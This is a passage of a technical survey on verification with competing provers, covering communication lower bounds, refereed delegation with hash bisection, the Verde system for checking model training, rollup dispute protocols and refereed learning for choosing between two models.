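Take the bits 1, 0, 1 at positions 0, 1 and 2 again, in the field with 17 elements. At the point t = 5, the weights of the three positions are 6, 2 and 10, so the value is 6 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 10 × 1 = 16. Suppose Alice holds the first two bits and Bob holds the third. Alice's part of the sum is 6 and Bob's is 10, so Bob sends Alice 10 and she adds it to her 6.

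Alice sends Bob the point, and he replies with one field element, however long the input is. For a circuit with 2⁴⁰ wires, the point takes 184 bits and the field element takes 23. They can exchange these messages before they contact the provers, because the point depends only on the verifier's coin tosses.

If f has a circuit of size s and depth d, Alice and Bob can compute it in r rounds, exchanging d^(1/r) · polylog(s) bits.

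### From communication to circuits

This result implies that a function that needs a lot of communication, even with two competing provers, cannot have a circuit that is both small and shallow.

The class NC contains the functions with circuits of polynomial size s and polylogarithmic depth d. These are roughly the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. The one-round protocol exchanges d · polylog(s) bits. For a function in NC, this is at most a fixed power of log n, because log s is at most a constant times log n and d is at most a power of log n. A proof that every one-round protocol for f needs more bits than any fixed power of log n would therefore show that f is outside NC. A lower bound of n^0.01 bits would be enough, because n^0.01 eventually exceeds every power of log n.

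Aaronson and Wigderson had given one-round protocols with polylogarithmic communication only for problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory. These problems are all in NC, so the same lower bound now has a stronger consequence. For protocols with more rounds, Aaronson and Wigderson showed that a lower bound for 3SAT could even separate P from NP. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause involves three variables. If no verifier can solve it while reading only polylog(N) bits of a formula of size N and exchanging only polylog(N) bits with the two provers, then P ≠ NP.

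These statements are attractive because they don't mention gates or circuits. Proving a circuit lower bound this way only requires showing that a few messages cannot carry enough information.

### How far anyone has got with the lower bounds

No published lower bound for competing provers seems strong enough to place a function outside NC. The nearest results are for Merlin–Arthur protocols, which provide a weaker kind of help. In these protocols, a single untrusted prover who knows both inputs sends one message, which Alice and Bob check by talking to each other and tossing coins.

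Even in this setting, a natural guess turned out to be wrong. The inner product of x and y is the number of positions where both strings have a 1. Klauck had shown that checking whether this number is zero takes at least about √n bits, and the expected answer was closer to n. Aaronson and Wigderson found a protocol with only about √n · log n bits:

1. Alice and Bob each arrange their bits in a square grid with √n rows and columns, and extend the grid to a low-degree polynomial over a field with between n and 2n elements.
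2. The prover sends a polynomial that is supposed to give each row's contribution to the inner product. It has degree below 2√n.
3. Bob picks a random row of the extended grid and sends Alice his values there. She checks the prover's polynomial at that row, and if it passes, she adds up its values over the original rows.

For n = 1,000,000, the prover and Bob together send about 3,000 field elements, or 63,000 bits. With two competing provers, the communication falls to polylog(n) bits in a single round, because the inner product has circuits of logarithmic depth.

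Watson (2026), in *Pseudodeterminism and MA ≠ NP^BPP in Communication Complexity*, reports that nobody has proved a Merlin–Arthur lower bound of larger order than √n for any explicitly defined function. *BQP^cc is not contained in MA^cc* (2026) gives a function that two players can compute with about log³ N quantum bits, but any Merlin–Arthur protocol for it needs at least about N^(1/12) ordinary bits.

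Much less is known about stronger kinds of help. One of these, symmetric alternation, closely resembles the competing-provers model. Two opposing provers each send one message without first being asked anything, and the players then confer and decide. The prover that is right can send a message that wins whatever the other sends. According to Watson, nobody has proved a lower bound of larger order than log N for any explicit function in this model. Two-round competing-provers protocols can do everything that symmetric alternation can, so lower bounds for them must be at least as hard to prove. The one-round protocols of Kol and Raz are more restricted, because Alice and Bob cannot confer after the provers reply, so one-round bounds may be easier to prove.

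Researchers need a lower bound for a particular function, not just a proof that most functions are hard. Aaronson and Wigderson show by counting that most functions on two n-bit strings have no Merlin–Arthur protocol that uses much fewer than n bits, because there are far more of these functions than such protocols. But researchers already knew from a similar count that most functions lie outside NC.

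Any such bound would be a major result, because researchers can prove so little about circuits directly. In *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String*, Chen, Hu and Ren (2025) point out that nobody has even proved that some problem in NEXP needs circuits of more than polynomial size. They prove new communication lower bounds and use them to show that the known algebraic techniques cannot establish certain circuit lower bounds.

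A recent result on AI debate has the same form, but would need a much smaller improvement. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must read, from the input and what two opposing debaters write, to decide f(x) correctly. If f has a circuit with s gates, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. One debater writes down the value of every gate, the other names a gate whose value is wrong, and the judge reads that gate's name and the values of the gate and its two inputs.

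Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge must read at least log₂ n bits whenever a function on n bits depends on its whole input. Raising this bound to log₂ n + 6 for a single function in NP would show that its circuits need at least 2^(log₂ n + 3) = 8n gates. They put the best known circuit lower bound for an explicit function at about 5n gates.

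## Delegating a computation to several servers

In refereed delegation, the provers are servers that run programs for a customer, who is the verifier. An honest prover does little more than run the customer's program, whereas in the circuit protocols of Kol and Raz it also has to calculate hundreds of polynomials. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) gives a refereed delegation method for every function that a computer can calculate efficiently.

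### Finding the step where two runs part

A computer's state is everything in its memory and its registers, which hold the few values the processor is working on. Each step of a program turns one state into the next by a fixed rule. If two provers start in the same state and finish in different ones, they must go from the same state to different states at some step. At least one of them got that step wrong, and the verifier can find out which by carrying out the step itself.

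A state can fill gigabytes, so the provers send a hash of it instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically of 256 bits. If the function is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, a prover that has sent the hash of one state can't later claim that it was the hash of another.

With two provers, the verifier proceeds as follows:

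1. It asks both provers for the hash of the final state. If the hashes match, it accepts the result and stops.
2. If they differ, it asks both provers for the hash of the state halfway through the run.
3. If these hashes match, it turns to the second half of the run, and otherwise to the first half. It goes on halving in this way until only one step is left.
4. It carries out that step and rejects the prover whose hash is wrong.

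Suppose a program starts with 1 and doubles it eight times. The honest prover reports 256. The cheater writes 33 instead of 32 at the fifth step, continues doubling, and reports 264. The verifier asks both provers for a hash of the state after step 4, and both send the hash of 16. For the state after step 6, they send the hashes of 64 and 66, and for the state after step 5, the hashes of 32 and 33. The verifier doubles 16 itself, gets 32, and rejects the cheater.

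Each question halves the disputed part of the run, much as Kol and Raz's verifier narrows down the layers of a circuit. A run of 10¹² steps takes 40 questions, because log₂ 10¹² is about 39.9. Each prover answers with 40 hashes of 32 bytes, or 1,280 bytes in total. A run twice as long needs one more question.

The verifier can't hold the whole state in step 4, so the provers hash each state with a Merkle tree. They hash each word of memory, then hash the results in pairs until one hash remains at the top. To prove the value of a word, a prover sends the word and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recalculates the path to the top. For a memory of 2³⁰ words, the prover sends 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, along with the word.

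A single step reads or writes only a few words. Nehab and Teixeira describe how one prover sends a log of all these words, with a proof for each. The verifier checks the values read against the hash that both provers accept, calculates the values written, and updates the hash. The prover that sent the log wins if the result matches the hash it claimed, and loses otherwise.

If the provers all agree, an honest prover only has to run the program and hash the final state. In a dispute, it must also recompute intermediate states. If it keeps a copy of the state at the start of the stretch still in dispute, it repeats at most half the run for the first question, a quarter for the second, and so on, or less than one extra run in total. It must also hash its memory once per question.

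### Which guarantees depend on the hash

There are far more possible states than hashes, so collisions exist, though nobody can find them in practice. But the cheaters in Feige and colleagues' model have unlimited computing power, so they could find them. In step 4, such a cheater could send a false memory value that produces the same hash at the top of the tree as the true value. The verifier would then calculate a false new state and reject the honest prover.

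*Refereed delegation of computation*, the journal version from 2013, adds a second protocol, which takes one round and doesn't rely on hashing. It extends the polynomial methods of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Feige and Kilian. Its guarantee is statistical, meaning that even cheaters with unlimited computing power can mislead the verifier only with small probability. All one-round protocols known at the time for a single server worked only against cheaters with limited computing power.

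| | Protocol with hashes | One-round protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What it can check | any efficiently computable function | log-space uniform NC circuits |
| Rounds | about log₂ t for t steps | 1 |
| Cheaters it withstands | those that cannot find collisions | all |

NC covers only circuits of small depth, so the restriction to NC excludes programs whose steps must run in a long sequence. Another practical advantage of the protocol with hashes is that its verifier tosses no coins and keeps no secrets, so the provers can read each other's messages without harm. Nehab and Teixeira credit hashing with removing the need for private channels, which matters when the verifier is a public ledger.

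Canetti and colleagues also adapted the protocol to x86, the instruction set of most personal computers, and built a prototype called Quin that runs Windows programs. They tried several settings on live cloud servers and judged it practical and efficient for the servers and the client. Nehab and Teixeira later timed a similar system on a program of about 10.2 billion instructions. The program took 109 seconds without hashing, 250 seconds with hashing on one processor core, and 163 seconds with the hashing shared among eight cores. Their version takes a hash about every 17 million steps, whereas the original needs only a final hash unless there is a dispute.

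### Checking how someone trained a model

Customers who rent computers to train a machine-learning model have the same problem. A lazy provider might stop training early, and a malicious one might insert a backdoor. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to this case. Eight of the nine authors worked for Gensyn, a decentralised machine-learning company, so they had a commercial interest in showing that the method works.

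The state here consists of the model's parameters and the optimizer's values, which govern how training adjusts those parameters. Hashing the state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 15 seconds, which is too long to repeat after every training step, so Verde narrows the dispute in two phases.

**Phase 1** finds the training step. Each prover saves N checkpoints, spread over the run, and sends their hashes. The verifier finds the first one that differs. The provers then repeat the stretch just before it with N finer checkpoints, and continue until the stretch is a single training step. With N = 100, a run of a million training steps needs three such levels, while halving would take 20 questions. The provers repeat at most

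1/100 + 1/100² + 1/100³ + … ≈ 1.01%

of the run. For the 8-billion-parameter model, however, 100 checkpoints take up a few terabytes. With N = 20, a few hundred gigabytes are enough, but the provers repeat a little over 5% of the run.

**Phase 2** finds the disputed operation within that training step. A training step is a network of operations, such as matrix multiplications, in which some operations use the results of others. For each operation, the provers hash a record of its type, its connections, and its input and output data. The verifier finds the first record that differs. The checkpoint hashes in phase 1 are Merkle trees over these same records, so a prover can't use different records in the two phases.

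What the verifier does next depends on where the two records differ:

- If they differ in the type of operation or its connections, the verifier consults the customer's description of the model.
- If they differ in the input data, it asks for a proof that the data came from the last checkpoint, or looks at the earlier operation that produced them, about which the provers agree.
- If they differ only in the output, it carries out the operation itself.

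Arun and colleagues estimate that a single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

This works only if honest provers get results that are identical to the last bit. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds to 100. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many parallel units, and different GPU models split them differently. Two honest provers could therefore send different hashes, and the verifier would reject one of them as a cheater.

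*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) describes this as a basic weakness of the approach for machine learning, where approximate arithmetic is common. Verde addresses it with RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps can still calculate different entries of the result in parallel, but it always adds the terms of each entry in the same order.

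This makes the GPUs slower. The introduction to *Verde* puts the extra time for large matrix multiplications at under 30%, but its benchmarks show about 35% on one GPU and 60–70% on another. For whole models, the extra time varies widely:

| Model and task | T4 GPU, 16 GB | A100 GPU, 40 GB |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), inference | 74% | 84% |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | 312% |
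| Llama (1 billion parameters), inference | 218% | 58% |
| Llama (1 billion parameters), training | 374% | 67% |

The 60% that Arun and colleagues quote for the 1-billion-parameter model is therefore for the better GPU. The 8-billion-parameter model took 98% longer for inference and 126% longer for fine-tuning on an 80 GB A100.

The customer also has to pay at least two provers. Training the 1-billion-parameter model on two A100s costs 2 × 1.67 ≈ 3.3 times as much as a single ordinary run, and on two T4s about 9.5 times as much. A cryptographic proof needs only one untrusted prover, but Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program itself. Even for a 125-million-parameter model, they report that such a proof takes over a minute for one forward pass and about 15 minutes for one training step.

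The advantage over cryptographic proofs holds even on the less favourable benchmarks. But RepOps guarantees identical results only when each prover uses a single GPU, and its implementation supports only 32-bit arithmetic. Large training runs use many GPUs and often lower precision, so the customers with the most at stake can't yet use RepOps. Arun and colleagues also discuss a rival method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, which calculates in higher precision and records how it rounds. It slows training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by only 20–40%, but produces 18 MB of rounding data at every training step.

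If all k provers lie, Verde's verifier exposes k − 1 of them and then accepts the last one's wrong output. The customer cannot tell this from a successful check. Arun and colleagues therefore want provers that are unlikely to collude or to fail together, as provers renting the same data centre might.

### An attacker with many names

Blockchains use refereed delegation on the largest scale. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Each computer repeats every calculation, so the blockchain can do little more work than one ordinary computer. An optimistic rollup moves the calculations elsewhere, and someone posts the result on the blockchain. The blockchain accepts this result unless somebody else posts a different one within a challenge period. If there is a dispute, the blockchain uses a program called a smart contract to act as the verifier.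 *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* gives protocols of this kind for two and for n servers, with proofs of security. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues wrote that rollups secured more than $40 billion in assets at the time.

On a public blockchain, anyone can act as a prover, so people who doubt that an honest prover will turn up can run one themselves. But an attacker can also join under as many names as it can pay for, which is known as a Sybil attack. The protocols of Feige and colleagues fix the number of provers, n, so eliminating n − 1 cheaters one at a time is feasible, but on a public blockchain the attacker chooses n.

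Canetti and colleagues suggested two ways to deal with several provers. The verifier can run a series of disputes among all the provers, eliminating at least one cheater each time, or each prover can dispute simultaneously with every prover that reports a different result. With 300 false claims, the first method can take 300 rounds, and the second requires the honest prover to conduct 300 disputes at once.

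A knockout tournament would need far fewer rounds. With 301 provers, the honest one would have to win at most nine matches. But as in the board-game matches, a cheater can back the correct result and lose on purpose, which would eliminate that result too. Nehab and Teixeira prevent this by having each prover commit to the whole run at the start by posting a computation hash, the root of a Merkle tree built from the hashes of all the states in order.

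To find the disputed step, the verifier starts at the top of the two trees. It asks for the two hashes directly below, checks that they combine to give the one above, and follows the branch where the two claims differ. In the doubling example, a prover that has committed to the run 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, ... can't later say that the fifth state was 33, because the hashes would not match. The prover can refuse to answer, but any other prover with the same computation hash can answer in its place.

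The verifier therefore decides between claims and no longer needs to know which server defends each one. The original protocol requires an addressable network, but with computation hashes the messages can be unsigned.

A computation hash that covers every step would take too long to calculate. Nehab and Teixeira have the provers record only every 2²⁴th state at first, about 611 states for their program of 10.2 billion instructions. When two claims differ between two recorded states, the verifier holds a smaller tournament over that stretch, with states recorded more often. Their test used four such levels, and the program calculated electricity bills for 100 households. The single honest prover won against 300 dishonest ones, which falsified the data or the results in different ways. The tournament took 128 minutes with all the provers on one 48-core machine, and Nehab and Teixeira estimate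 36 minutes if each prover had eight cores of its own.

### Attacks on the honest prover's time

An attacker can also try to keep the honest prover's messages off the blockchain, for example by buying all the block space. The verifier can't tell whether a silent prover is cheating or being blocked. Designers of these systems usually assume that an attacker can block messages on Ethereum for at most a week in total, so they make the challenge period a week long.

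*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) compares several ways to set deadlines. If each answer has its own one-week deadline and a match takes 40 answers, a cheater that gives each of its 20 answers at the last moment can make the match last 20 weeks. A chess clock, which gives each side one week for the whole match, cuts this to about two weeks. But a tournament against 65,536 false claims has 16 rounds, so it could still take about 32 weeks.

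Dave spreads the single week allowed for blocking over the whole dispute. Each match allows for only a few hours of blocking, and a claim that runs out of time gets a mark against it instead of being eliminated. If the allowance is 24 hours, an attacker with a week of blocking can make the honest claim run out of time in at most seven rounds. The verifier eliminates a claim only when it has more marks than blocking could explain. It groups claims with similar numbers of marks, so the attacker can't sacrifice some of its claims to protect others.

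With groups of eight, Nehab and colleagues calculate that 65,536 false claims could delay the result by about 25 days, or 40 days if the attacker also used its full week of blocking. For 4.3 billion false claims, the figures are 29 and 47 days. In their abstract, they promise a result within two to five challenge periods, but 47 days is more than six. These figures rest partly on a computer search for the attacker's best strategy. The search covered only up to 4,096 claims and did not prove that the strategy is best for larger numbers.

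In BoLD, the dispute system of the Arbitrum rollup, the honest side instead disputes all the false claims at once, which adds only one challenge period. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) reports that BoLD went live on Ethereum on 12 February 2025, with about $10 billion at stake. An honest prover needs at most about 60 transactions in the one-week challenge period.

The same analysis estimates the cost of blocking the honest prover's transactions. About 2% of Ethereum's blocks, or some 1,000 a week, come from operators that use the default software to choose transactions. To keep one of the honest prover's transactions out of such a block, an attacker would have to outbid it for almost all the remaining space, which is at least 59 times as much as the honest prover needs. The honest prover's ability to get through therefore depends partly on money.

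### Deposits, and who pays the honest prover

Most of these systems require a deposit with each claim, and a prover that loses a dispute forfeits its deposit. This makes it expensive to post thousands of false claims, and the forfeited deposits can pay for the honest prover's work. Nehab and Teixeira describe a scheme in which the winner of a dispute gets its own deposit back plus half of the loser's, and the other half is destroyed. With deposits of $1,000, a prover that exposes a cheater earns $500. An attacker that plays both sides to gain time loses $500 in each dispute.

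The right size for a deposit is hard to find. Nehab and Teixeira argue that if the deposit is small compared with the money at stake, an attacker may find it worthwhile to keep losing deposits to delay the result indefinitely. But if the deposit grows with the money at stake, only wealthy provers can take part, which leaves fewer provers who might be honest.

An honest prover can also run out of money. According to Nehab and colleagues, the honest side must be able to put up 13.4% of whatever the attacker is willing to lose in BoLD, and 51% in the dispute system of Optimism, another rollup. In Dave, the honest side's costs grow only with the logarithm of the attacker's losses, and it gets them back afterwards. These comparisons come from the research arm of Cartesi, which develops a competing system. In all three systems, however, a lone honest prover that can't afford to finish a dispute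 loses it, so Nehab and colleagues define "one honest player" as a unit of resources.

*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes tournaments for the Bitcoin blockchain in which provers pay some deposits only when a dispute arises, so they don't have to lock up money permanently. Its guarantee assumes that honest provers respond immediately and that no attacker can delay their messages beyond a fixed time limit. The paper sets the initial capital requirements so that an attacker can't exhaust the honest provers' resources.

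Another weakness of paying rewards from forfeited deposits is that, if nobody cheats, a prover earns nothing for repeating every calculation to look for errors. If provers therefore stop checking, a cheater may go unchallenged. Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, design payments that lead two provers to report the correct result when they care only about their fees and computing costs. The verifier never has to check the result. For a program with T steps and memory of size S, the verifier only needs to be capable of work proportional to log S + log T, and each prover's work grows by a factor of about log S.

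Akbari Nodehi and colleagues also replace the malicious prover with a self-interested one. In their model, provers earn a reward when the verifier accepts their answers, so even a cheater has a reason to keep its answers close enough to the correct ones to be accepted. The verifier has some chance of recovering a good estimate even if most provers are cheaters, and adding more cheaters doesn't change the outcome. This works for approximate arithmetic, but an estimate is weaker than the exact answer that one honest prover guarantees. Both models depend on what the provers stand to gain. In a rollup that holds $10 billion, a false result could be worth far more to a prover than any fee for an honest result.

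## Choosing the better of two models with one honest prover

In refereed delegation, the verifier knows the program and its input, so it can settle a dispute by carrying out one step itself. Someone choosing between two machine-learning models may be unable to do this. The models may be black boxes, which give outputs without showing how they were produced, and the right answers may be expensive to find. For example, two models may disagree about whether a protein has a certain property, and only a laboratory experiment can show which is right. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues give such a verifier two provers, at least one of them honest. One can picture each prover as promoting one of the models.

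### How good the choice must be

The two models are A and B. A model's loss is its average error over inputs drawn from a distribution D. With zero-one loss, a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0, so the loss is the share of inputs the model gets wrong.

If the models are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one the verifier picks, so the definition allows some slack. In an (α, η, β)-refereed learning protocol, the verifier's choice must satisfy

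loss of the chosen model ≤ α · (the smaller of the two losses) + η

with probability at least 1 − β, whichever prover is honest and whatever the other one does. Here α is the multiplicative slack, η is the additive slack, and β is the failure probability.

Suppose α = 1.1, η = 0.01 and β = 0.05, and the better model is wrong on 10% of inputs. The verifier must choose a model that is wrong on at most 1.1 × 10% + 1% = 12% of inputs, and it may fail with probability at most 5%. If the other model is wrong on 11.5%, either choice is acceptable.

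With no additive slack (η = 0), the task gets harder as the models get better. If one model is wrong on one input in a billion and the other on three in a billion, a verifier with α = 2 has to choose the first.

### One experiment for the whole comparison

When some additive slack is acceptable, a simple protocol is enough:

1. The verifier draws random inputs from D, on the order of 1/η² of them, and sends them to both provers.
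2. Each prover reports the true answer for every input.
3. If the provers differ on any answers, the verifier picks one of these inputs and finds the truth itself. From then on it uses only the answers of the prover that was right.
4. It chooses the model that made fewer mistakes on these inputs.

With η = 0.01, a verifier working alone would need to run on the order of 10,000 experiments, but with two provers it needs to run at most one. The provers still have to carry out the experiments.

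A single untrusted prover saves the verifier less work. Canetti and colleagues adapt a 2021 method by Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, in which the verifier tests about 1/η inputs itself and hides them among the 1/η² it sends to the prover. With η = 0.01, the verifier runs about 100 experiments itself. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies a related task, in which a single prover supports a claim about one model's accuracy. It shows that for a tolerance of g, the verifier needs on the order of 1/g evaluations, and the verifier and prover together need on the order of 1/g². It also gives protocols that match both bounds.

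The single check in step 3 works only if everyone who measures the truth gets the same result. Canetti and colleagues assume that the source of true answers is deterministic, which guarantees this. But laboratory measurements vary, and experts who label data disagree about borderline cases. If an honest prover's measurement differs from the verifier's, the verifier may conclude that the honest prover is cheating, just as rounding differences between GPUs could make an honest server look dishonest.

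The single-prover protocols of Couteau and colleagues tolerate some disagreement of this kind. If the prover's and verifier's scores differ by κ on average, the protocols work as long as g is more than 2κ. For example, if two experts give opposite labels to 2% of inputs and agree on the rest, the protocols can check an accuracy claim to within 5 percentage points, but not 3.

### When the models hardly ever disagree

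Inputs on which A and B make the same prediction don't help the verifier choose between them. If a small multiplicative slack ε is also acceptable, so that α = 1 + ε, the verifier can discard these inputs before anyone runs an experiment. It draws about (1 + 1/ε²)/η inputs, and the provers find the truth for only about 1 + 1/ε² of them. This works because two models whose losses differ by more than η must disagree on more than a fraction η of inputs. With η = 0.01, such models should disagree on at least one draw in a hundred.

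The number of draws grows without limit as η approaches zero. Suppose each input is 100 bits long and the models disagree on 2⁴⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Random draws would then produce a disagreement about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Canetti and colleagues argue that even such small differences can matter, for example in medical imaging or finance, where tiny errors add up over time.

The verifier can't just ask the provers for examples, because a cheater promoting B would send only inputs on which B is right. The verifier could confirm that the models disagree on these inputs, but not that the cheater picked them at random. Canetti and colleagues solve this problem with two further protocols, certifiable sum and certifiable sample.

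### Counting the disagreements

Certifiable sum lets the verifier add up the values of any function t over all 2ᵈ inputs of d bits, even though it can look up t at only a few of them. To count disagreements, the verifier sets t(x) = 1 if A and B differ on x, and t(x) = 0 otherwise.

One prover states the total over all inputs and the total over each half. The verifier checks that the halves add up and asks the other prover which half is wrong. The first prover then splits that half in the same way, and so on until a single input is left. The verifier looks up t at that input and accepts or rejects the original claim. It then repeats the procedure with the provers' roles swapped.

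If a total is false, at least one of its halves is false, so an honest prover can always point to a false half. Repeating this for d rounds leads to a false value that the verifier can check. Every part of an honest prover's claim is true, so the claim survives any objection from the cheater. The verifier uses a total that survived.

Suppose there are 16 inputs, numbered 0 to 15, and models A and B disagree on 3, 9 and 12. A is right on 3 and 12, and B is right on 9. Both are wrong on 6. A's loss is therefore 2/16 and B's is 3/16. A cheater promoting B wants to hide input 12, so it claims there are only two disagreements.

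| Inputs in dispute | Cheater's claim for the lower half | Cheater's claim for the upper half | Half the honest prover calls false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 1 | 1 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 | 0 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 0 | 0 | 12–13 |
| 12–13 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The verifier runs both models on input 12, sees that they differ, and rejects the cheater's total. The honest prover's total of three survives.

With inputs of 100 bits, checking each claim takes 100 rounds, even though there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs. In the failed single-prover protocol for circuits, the verifier had to guess at every layer which of two values was false. Here the other prover tells the verifier which is false, so the verifier needs neither coin tosses nor low-degree polynomials, and the total is always correct.

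### Drawing one of them at random

Once the verifier knows there are three disagreements, it picks a random number k from 1 to 3 and asks both provers for the kth disagreement in increasing order. Suppose it picks 3. The honest prover sends 12, and the cheater sends 9, where B is right.

The verifier confirms that the models differ on 9, then uses certifiable sum to count the disagreements below 9. The third disagreement must have two below it, but 9 has only one, so the verifier rejects 9. It accepts 12, which has two. The provers only look up the input that corresponds to the verifier's random number, so they can't influence the draw.

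If some inputs are more likely than others, certifiable sample gives each disagreement a stretch of a line as long as its probability. Suppose the models disagree on inputs 3, 9 and 12, which have probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The verifier picks a random position between 0 and 0.4, say 0.25, and the provers name the input whose stretch contains it. An honest prover names 9. The verifier uses certifiable sum to confirm that the disagreements before 9 have a total probability of 0.2, so the stretch for 9 runs from 0.2 to 0.3. The protocol has to round the probabilities, but using enough digits makes the effect on the sample arbitrarily small.

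### What the verifier gets

With yes-or-no predictions, exactly one model is wrong on each disagreement. Let a be the probability that only A is wrong on a random input, b the probability that only B is wrong, and c the probability that both are. If B's loss is more than 1 + ε times A's, then

b + c > (1 + ε)(a + c), and therefore b > (1 + ε)a.

A is then wrong on less than 1/(2 + ε) of the disagreements, which is 40% for ε = 0.5. If A is instead the worse model by the same factor, it is wrong on more than 60% of them, so the verifier only has to distinguish these two cases. The number of disagreements it must sample doesn't depend on how rare they are. With β = 0.05, the sample size Canetti and colleagues use is about 1,200 for ε = 0.5 and 21,000 for ε = 0.1.

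The verifier can find the true values for these inputs itself, or have the provers report them and check one value on which they differ. The same method works for its other look-ups, including the models' predictions. In the example, the provers might disagree about what A predicts for input 12. The verifier would then run A on that input and identify the dishonest prover without needing an experiment.

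For zero-one loss, the verifier therefore chooses a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times the better model's. This takes at most one look-up and about (1 + 1/ε²) · poly(d) bits of communication, where poly(d) is some fixed power of d.

Other losses also depend on the size of an error. Suppose the models disagree on 100 equally likely inputs. A is off by 1 on 99 of them, where B is exact, and B is off by 1,000 on the last, where A is exact. B is much worse overall, but a random sample of 20 disagreements would miss its one large error 80% of the time. Canetti and colleagues therefore sample each input in proportion to its probability in D times the distance between the two predictions, because when two predictions are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. The last input is then drawn with probability 1,000/1,099, or about 91%.

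For each draw, the verifier computes A's share of the models' combined error, and it chooses A if the average share is below half. This guarantees a loss within a factor of 3 + ε of the better model's, which is weaker than the guarantee for zero-one loss. Let μ be the average distance between the two predictions. A's average share is at most its loss divided by μ. Since μ is at least the difference between the losses, if B's loss is more than 3 + ε times A's, then μ is more than 2 + ε times A's loss. A's average share is then below 1/(2 + ε), which is less than half.

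Canetti and colleagues say in their abstract that a verifier with a single prover would need the truth at almost every point of the domain to do as well. They don't prove this, but cite lower bounds by Goldwasser and her co-authors on the 2021 method. The claim can't apply to a verifier that can run the models as often as it likes, because it could run both on every input, find all the disagreements without a prover, and test a random sample of them. With long inputs this would take far too many runs, so the two provers do this work instead.

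### What the verifier has to be able to look up

These results assume that the verifier can choose which input to test and can look up how likely any input is under D. Canetti and colleagues prove that a verifier lacking either ability needs at least c/η samples for some constant c, however much multiplicative slack it has. With η = 0, no number of samples is enough.

Suppose first that the verifier can't choose what to test and only receives random inputs with their true answers. A and B differ on a single input, which turns up with probability η, and one of them is always right. The cheater behaves as an honest prover would if the other model were always right. Until the input where A and B differ turns up, the verifier sees the same thing whichever model is always right. Kol and Raz's verifier needs its trusted reading of the input for a similar reason.

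Now suppose the verifier can test any input but doesn't know how likely each input is. A is wrong on only one input, and B is wrong only on a different one. One of these inputs turns up with probability η, and the other never does. The verifier can confirm both errors, but it can't tell which one matters until one of the two inputs turns up.

For real-world data, such as patients' scans, nobody can look up the probability of a given input. The verifier therefore has to accept some additive slack and use the simpler protocols, which need only random draws from D.

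There may be a way around this if a program generates the data. Couteau and colleagues treat the program's random starting string as the input, and every such string is equally likely. Doing the same in refereed learning would give the verifier a distribution whose probabilities it knows. However, the verifier's choice of model would then be reliable only for the generated data, which Couteau and colleagues note is rarely what people want to evaluate.

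### Exponential work for the provers

To count and number the disagreements, an honest prover has to know where they are. If it knows nothing about the models in advance, it may have to run them on almost every input. Suppose each model answers "yes" on one secret input and "no" on all others, and one model is always right. Nobody can tell which model is right until they find one of the secret inputs, which takes on the order of 2ᵈ attempts. For d = 100, this would take around 40 trillion years at a billion attempts per second.

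Seeing the models' code doesn't remove the difficulty. Canetti and colleagues show that a protocol with no additive slack could be used to solve 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Given a formula φ, model A answers "yes" if φ holds and its first variable is true, and model B does the same when that variable is false. Someone secretly tosses a coin to choose which model counts as the truth, then runs the protocol.

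If φ can be satisfied, the models differ and only one has zero loss, so the verifier must pick it with probability at least 2/3. If φ can't be satisfied, both models always answer "no", and the verifier can only guess the result of the coin flip. Repeating this many times shows whether the verifier is right more than half the time, and so whether φ can be satisfied. If 3SAT takes exponential time, as many researchers believe, then either the provers or the verifier must take exponential time too.

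Provers can be fast if they know enough about the models' structure. Canetti and colleagues consider models that each depend on only j of the d input bits, and assume that all inputs are equally likely. The provers then need to try at most 2²ʲ combinations. With j = 10, this is about a million, even if the input has thousands of bits.

The verifier can learn which bits matter from the provers. To show that a bit is relevant, a prover sends two inputs that differ only in that bit and for which the model makes different predictions. The verifier checks each pair by running the model twice, so a cheater can't pass off an irrelevant bit as relevant. No relevant bit is missing, because the honest prover sends a pair for every one.

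### Provers that want their own model to win

A company promoting its own model has no particular reason to follow a protocol. Canetti and colleagues remark, however, that the guarantees still seem to hold between strategic provers with opposing goals. As support, they point to a refereed delegation protocol in commercial use, which they say gives competing provers a reason to be truthful, and they mention similar behaviour in AI debate.

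The commercial example is Verde, the system for checking how someone trained a model. It shows a company relying on the one-honest-prover assumption, but it is weak evidence that self-interest makes the assumption true. Arun and colleagues still assume at least one honest trainer, and they list incentives among the problems to solve before their method can work in practice. Somebody has to pay the trainers, both for the training and for answering the verifier's questions in a dispute.

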